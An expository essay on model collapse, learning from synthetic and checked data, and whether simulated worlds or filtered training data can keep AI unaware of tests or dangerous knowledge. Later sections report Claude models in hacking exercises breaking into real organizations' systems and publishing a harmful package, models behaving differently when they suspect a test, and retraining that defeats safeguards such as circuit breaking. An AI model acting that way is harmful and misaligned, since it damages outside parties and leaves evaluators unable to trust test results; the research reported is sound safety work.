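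Suppose the original data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A model draws n samples from the curve, fits a new bell curve to them and discards the old one. If it measures variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, then

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

The variance shrinks because samples lie slightly closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true one. With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it remains (0.99¹⁰⁰).

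Statisticians can correct for this loss by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. Both results can hold because a few enormous values can keep an average constant while the rest shrink. For example, if a number rises or falls by half each round with equal probability, its expected value never changes. But one rise and one fall together leave only 75% of it, so it shrinks towards zero in nearly every run. With the corrected formula and n = 100, the variance in a typical run also falls to a little over a third of its starting value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters in practice, rather than the average, because developers train only one series of models.

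Rare cases disappear much sooner. A case that makes up one in n of the data has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next n samples. If it is absent, and the next model can produce only what it has seen, that model will never produce it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for nine generations. Without any of the original text, the models' perplexity worsened by about 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. The experiment probably exaggerated the problem, because the models generated text by searching for likely continuations, which removes unusual phrases faster than ordinary sampling does.

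The bell curve shows how much a little real data helps. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round are drawn fresh from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of its original value instead of falling towards zero.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to everything collected so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that keep errors from growing don't have to come from people.

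Keeping the data provably helps in simple linear models. Measured in units of the first round's error, each round adds 1 if new data replace the old, so the error after 100 rounds is 100. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most about 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The error then stays below about 1.64, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6. If developers generate a larger dataset each round but discard the earlier data, round i adds about 1/i, so the error is about 5 after 100 rounds but grows without limit.

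Accumulating data didn't completely solve the problem. A series of models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse, and the later ones seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Later work focuses more on where data ultimately come from than on whether they are synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data generation after generation. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can safely learn entirely from another model's output, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a series of simple networks, each learning from the one before, can settle on a well-structured dataset instead of losing it.

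*Position* (2025), a paper about the meaning of "model collapse", adds that people often overlook how long collapse takes. In a simple model of data with a fixed set of possible outcomes, the expected number of rounds before all variety is lost is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. A dataset of billions of items would take billions of rounds to lose all variety, so *Position* concludes that there is virtually no present threat of total collapse. Rare cases could still disappear long before then.

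These results make collapse look avoidable, but avoiding it only preserves what the original data could teach. Exceeding the data requires something else.

### Outperforming every teacher

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. The model cannot try out moves against an opponent during training, so its advantage must come from combining what different players knew.

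They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which favors the moves that the model considers most likely. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T changes it to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of four different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature T = 1 also plays the best move 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, this rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. This happens because the players' errors are spread over four moves, so each mistake is less common than the best move.

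The model can outperform each player it learned from because it pools their knowledge, but pooling doesn't work when most players make the same mistake, as they once did about two bishops against a knight. A discovery that none of them made would have to come from another source.

Low temperature also has a drawback. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the original stories with generated ones, errors grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Favoring the most common answer removes mistakes, but also rare answers that were right. One model can benefit from this, but a long series of models that each learn from the last may lose most of its variety.

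### What an outside check adds

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set and tries each one eight times independently. If it trained on all its attempts, about 70% of its examples would be wrong. If a program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones, the remaining examples are all correct and cover about 94% of the problems (1 − 0.7⁸). *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples.

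The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because each verdict from the checker adds information, up to 0.88 bits in this example. A proof checker applies the rules of logic, so its verdicts can lead a model to new theorems but not to new facts about enzymes. A trial in a laboratory or on a real road can reveal facts that nobody knew. If the checker is the model's own most common answer, its verdicts become less reliable as the problems get harder, as they did in *R-Zero*.

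A small number of real trials can make a learned simulator much more useful. In DreamGym, agents that practiced in simulation and then took 5,000 real steps did better on average in all three environments than agents that took 80,000 real steps without simulated practice. The choice of trials also matters. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the results of AI experiments. The system runs a few of the proposals with the best predicted results and gives the real outcomes back to the model. Testing these proposals is most valuable because a proposal may rank highly only because the simulator is wrong about it.

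## Can a simulated or filtered world keep a capable AI from learning certain things?

A developer may want to keep an AI from learning some things, such as how to make a virus more dangerous or that people are testing the AI. If an environment limits what an AI can learn, the developer could leave these things out of it by building a whole artificial world or just by removing some documents from the training data.

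### A world without computers

jacob_cannell, who argued that a perfect reasoner inside Pac-Man could never learn about humans, wanted to use such ignorance for safety. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposed raising a community of humanlike AIs in a virtual universe, where they would believe that they were human. Their operators could listen to their thoughts and pause or rewind their world. The AIs would not try to escape, because they would have no reason to think there was anywhere to escape to. He also wanted them to do useful research, so he suggested altering their world to delay their own invention of AI. For example, one world could have advanced brain science but poor computers, and another the reverse.

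Twelve years later, writing as Jake Cannell, he gave more weight to testing values in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He proposed "simboxes", mostly low-tech fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology and the inhabitants have no words for computation or simulation. Human judges would watch how the AIs treated one another without the AIs learning anything about them. In one possible final test, the most successful AI could either keep permanent power over its world or give up its life to resurrect all the others. An AI that doesn't know it is being tested has no reason to fake its choice. Cannell also wanted to exclude religions with a divine judge, because believers might behave well only for the reward.

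He doubts that intelligence alone would be enough to uncover the secret. Someone with Einstein's brain who grew up in a village in 400 BCE might have become a Plato at best, and more likely a farmer. He grants that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short lifetime, but he expects the first human-level AIs to have far less computing power.

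Cannell warned against putting an AI that had absorbed much of the internet into a simbox, because it could work out that it was in a simulation and spoil the test. Today's leading language models all learn from internet text, so a developer who followed his plan would have to give up the source of most of their knowledge.

### How closely should the world resemble ours?

Readers raised several objections to the 2010 proposal. One thought the AIs would soon build microscopes and telescopes and find flaws in their world. jacob_cannell replied that the simulator would need to compute only what the AIs looked at, and that eyes developed in a simulated world would be tuned to its images. The same reader doubted that a cure for cancer from the virtual world would work in ours, so people would have to retest everything. jacob_cannell replied that the virtual world could be very close to ours. But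 a world that contains our diseases, physics and history gives the AIs far more evidence about the people who built it.

Another reader objected that anyone able to build such a world, with intelligent inhabitants, would have little left to learn from running it. But people can learn a lot from a simulation whose rules they wrote themselves, as they did from AlphaZero. The objection applies better to the plan's starting point, since developers would need a design for a humanlike mind before they could test whether it was kind. Another objection was that many humans are not kind to those with less power. jacob_cannell answered that the virtual world was only one safeguard among several. When someone pointed out that he was proposing to confine a civilization for economic gain, he admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications. In his 2022 essay, he suggests avoiding or faking some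 of the AIs' suffering and storing their minds so that people could revive them later.

In *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), Peter McCluskey reviewed the 2022 essay and worried most that a realistic enough world would need too much computing power. A small village might reveal many kinds of psychopath, but not how an AI would treat outsiders. A world with few resources might make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world that looked as large as ours, it might try to build a computer the size of a planet, which the simulator could not run. Cannell replied that minds in his worlds would be separate from matter, so matter there would not have to support computers. That avoids the problem, but then the test can't show what an AI would do with a real data center.

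A simbox also tests a design rather than a particular AI. The developer would use the winning design to train a new AI in our world. Cannell thinks that training data shape a mind more than its architecture does, so the new AI might turn out quite different from the one tested. He answers that the design would include a mechanism for learning what others want and adopting their goals, whoever they are. The plan depends on this mechanism working equally well after training in two very different worlds, and the essay reports no experiment that tests this.

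McCluskey saw promise in the idea but expected it to fail by default, either because simboxes would cost too much to compete with other ways of training AI or because developers would release AIs after too little testing.

### Removing a subject from the library

Filtering training data takes far fewer resources than building a simulated world. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous ones.

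Their filter began with a list of key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and remove only those that were about the subject. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

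Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that test, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

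The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The models were substantially resistant to this training, while earlier safeguards, added after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The best of these, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. This suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never acquired most of it. Still, the retraining used only about 1/1,800 as much data as the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not a very large amount.

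Filtering gave no protection once the information was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models could still read and use a scientific text, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking did make models worse at using the abstracts, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. Even the combination failed, however, when the team both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts. Filtering's weakness could also be useful to a company that runs its own model, because the company could connect the model to a database on the subject for trusted users only.

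The team also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better. Someone building an artificial world could have a similar problem, since even invented facts can reveal how a subject works.

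Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

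All these models were far weaker than today's best, which might reconstruct some missing facts. A capable model whose training data never mentioned Neptune might infer from Uranus's orbit that the planet exists, as Le Verrier did, but it could not work out what astronomers had named it. Filtering should therefore work best for facts that can't be inferred from the remaining data.

Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not from developing a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. The idea that the world might be a simulation isn't precise knowledge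 either, and Cannell concedes that Plato came vaguely close to it without knowing about computers.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

Current models know about simulations, and developers often train and test them in simulated environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents that involved this knowledge. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error gave the model internet access, and it broke into real organizations' systems.

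Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted what the models had written in their reasoning. It reported that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

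The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions and published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers later showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of it, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of the results the researchers assessed. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction that said there was no internet. But even without being asked, the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

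Anthropic suggests that training in simulations may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation. Suppose 99 of every 100 tasks in a model's experience were simulated. A clue that is 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation would raise the probability that the current task is real from 1% to only 17%. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 80%, and a third to 99%. So a model with this experience could reasonably dismiss the first clue, but not a long series of them.

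It could go on dismissing them if it assumed that the simulation was perfect, because no observation could count against a perfect simulation. A second model, which Anthropic had not released, used about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet was real and decided that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet. The best argument against that conclusion is that nobody was likely to build such a copy for a hacking exercise.

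Mythos 5's behavior also depended surprisingly little on what it said about its surroundings. Researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. It then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet reliably stopped it from carrying out the original plan. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In both cases, knowing more about the environment was not enough to prevent harm.

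The unreleased model's belief about whether its situation was real mattered more. It eventually recognized that it had broken into a real company's systems, and stopped. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never stopped when the sentence said that the internet was simulated.

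### Can models tell when they are in a test?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task than on ordinary chats. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test, it sometimes behaved somewhat worse. Today's models are much more capable than either of these, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so models may now recognize tests more often than these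 figures indicate.

These studies mainly measured whether models recognize tests, but the incidents involved mistaking a real environment for a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the period when the unreleased model was considering whether its internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

Recognizing a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved slightly better when it suspected a test, whereas the models in the hacking exercises did more harm when they thought nothing was real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as an actual simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model seemed to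 believe, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

It is therefore hard to tell from these percentages how a model will act in real use. Suppose a model acts recklessly in 30% of the tasks it believes are simulated and in none of those it believes are real. If it recognizes every test as a simulation, it will score 30%. In real use, it will act recklessly in 0.6% of tasks if it mistakes one real task in 50 for a simulation, but in 15% if it mistakes half of them. The test score is the same in both cases, and more tests in simulation could not show which is right, because they include no real tasks for the model to mistake for simulations.

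Cannell wanted to avoid this problem with AIs that had never heard of simulations. Developers of current models can instead try to train them to behave well whatever they believe about their surroundings. Anthropic has built training tasks that cannot be completed legitimately, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It gave one version of Mythos 5 a wider range of such training than the released version, then scored both from 1 to 10 on how far they argued their way past evidence or rules, where lower is better. The version with wider training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version, although these scores also come from simulations.
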